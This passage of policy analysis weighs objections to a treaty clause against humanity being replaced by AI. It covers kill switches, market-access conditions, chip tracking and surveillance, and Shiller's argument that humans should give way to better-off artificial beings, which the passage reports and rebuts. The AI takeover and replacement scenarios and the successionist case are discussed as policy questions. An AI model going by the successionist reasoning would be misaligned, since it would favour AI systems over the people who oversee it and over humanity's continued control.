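The most immediate objection is that the states where advanced AI is built would stay out. Trump's speech suggests the United States is unlikely to sign soon, and a treaty among the remaining states would not bind anyone able to build AI that could replace humanity. Supporters can reply that states that don't build advanced AI still buy it. At the Barbados summit, the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off an AI company's models in an emergency, and said this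 had to be a condition of the sale. Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call to gain access to markets. Large markets could make companies change their products by setting such conditions. But a company can train a dangerous system without selling it to anyone, so conditions on market access are only a partial answer.

A failed treaty could also weaken existing law. In 1996 the International Court of Justice examined the treaties on nuclear weapons and found no general ban in them. If half the world's governments rejected a clause against replacement, a developer's lawyers would argue that no such rule exists, since otherwise nobody would have needed to propose it. The drafters can reduce this danger with an article stating that the treaty does not affect states' existing duties. They could also avoid forcing a vote they expect to lose.

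Another objection concerns enforcement. Under the 2025 agreement, governments would track AI chips, interview researchers and restrict what they may study. The paper proposing it accepts that a state could misuse these powers, but argues that the alternative is worse, because between one and ten people might otherwise control the first superintelligence. The objection remains serious for a clause with no end date, because a government could justify ten years of emergency surveillance more easily than permanent surveillance.

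People who think AI successors could be worthy of humanity's place object to the aim of such a prohibition. The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that people have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if doing so requires comparatively little sacrifice. It concludes that if artificial beings could have better lives than humans, people should arrange their own extinction and leave the planet's resources to those beings. Shiller thus uses the language of future generations to reach the opposite conclusion from most advocates in this field.

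The revised clause partly answers Shiller's argument because it forbids less than the argument may suggest. People could still create artificial minds, give them rights and live beside them. The clause would only prevent humans from disappearing or losing control of government for good. Shiller could reply that humans would still be using resources that could support artificial beings with better lives.

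A second reply is that nobody can yet show that an AI system feels anything. If people died out in favour of machines that turned out to have no experiences, there would be no good lives left on Earth to justify the sacrifice, and nobody to notice the mistake. By waiting, people can still change their minds if the machines turn out to be worthy.

This argument supports a long delay better than a permanent ban. If researchers one day settled the question in the machines' favour, each further century of waiting would be a real loss by Shiller's standards. A supporter of the clause would then need to argue that the continuation of humankind matters in itself, or that no majority may end it for those who want to go on. The second claim is easier to defend. Even a worthy successor would have to replace some people who had not agreed to it, and under Article 54 their governments could refuse to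 repeal the clause. A successionist will object that this gives a single small state a veto over the future. That is true, and the clause would do little to prevent chosen succession without that veto.
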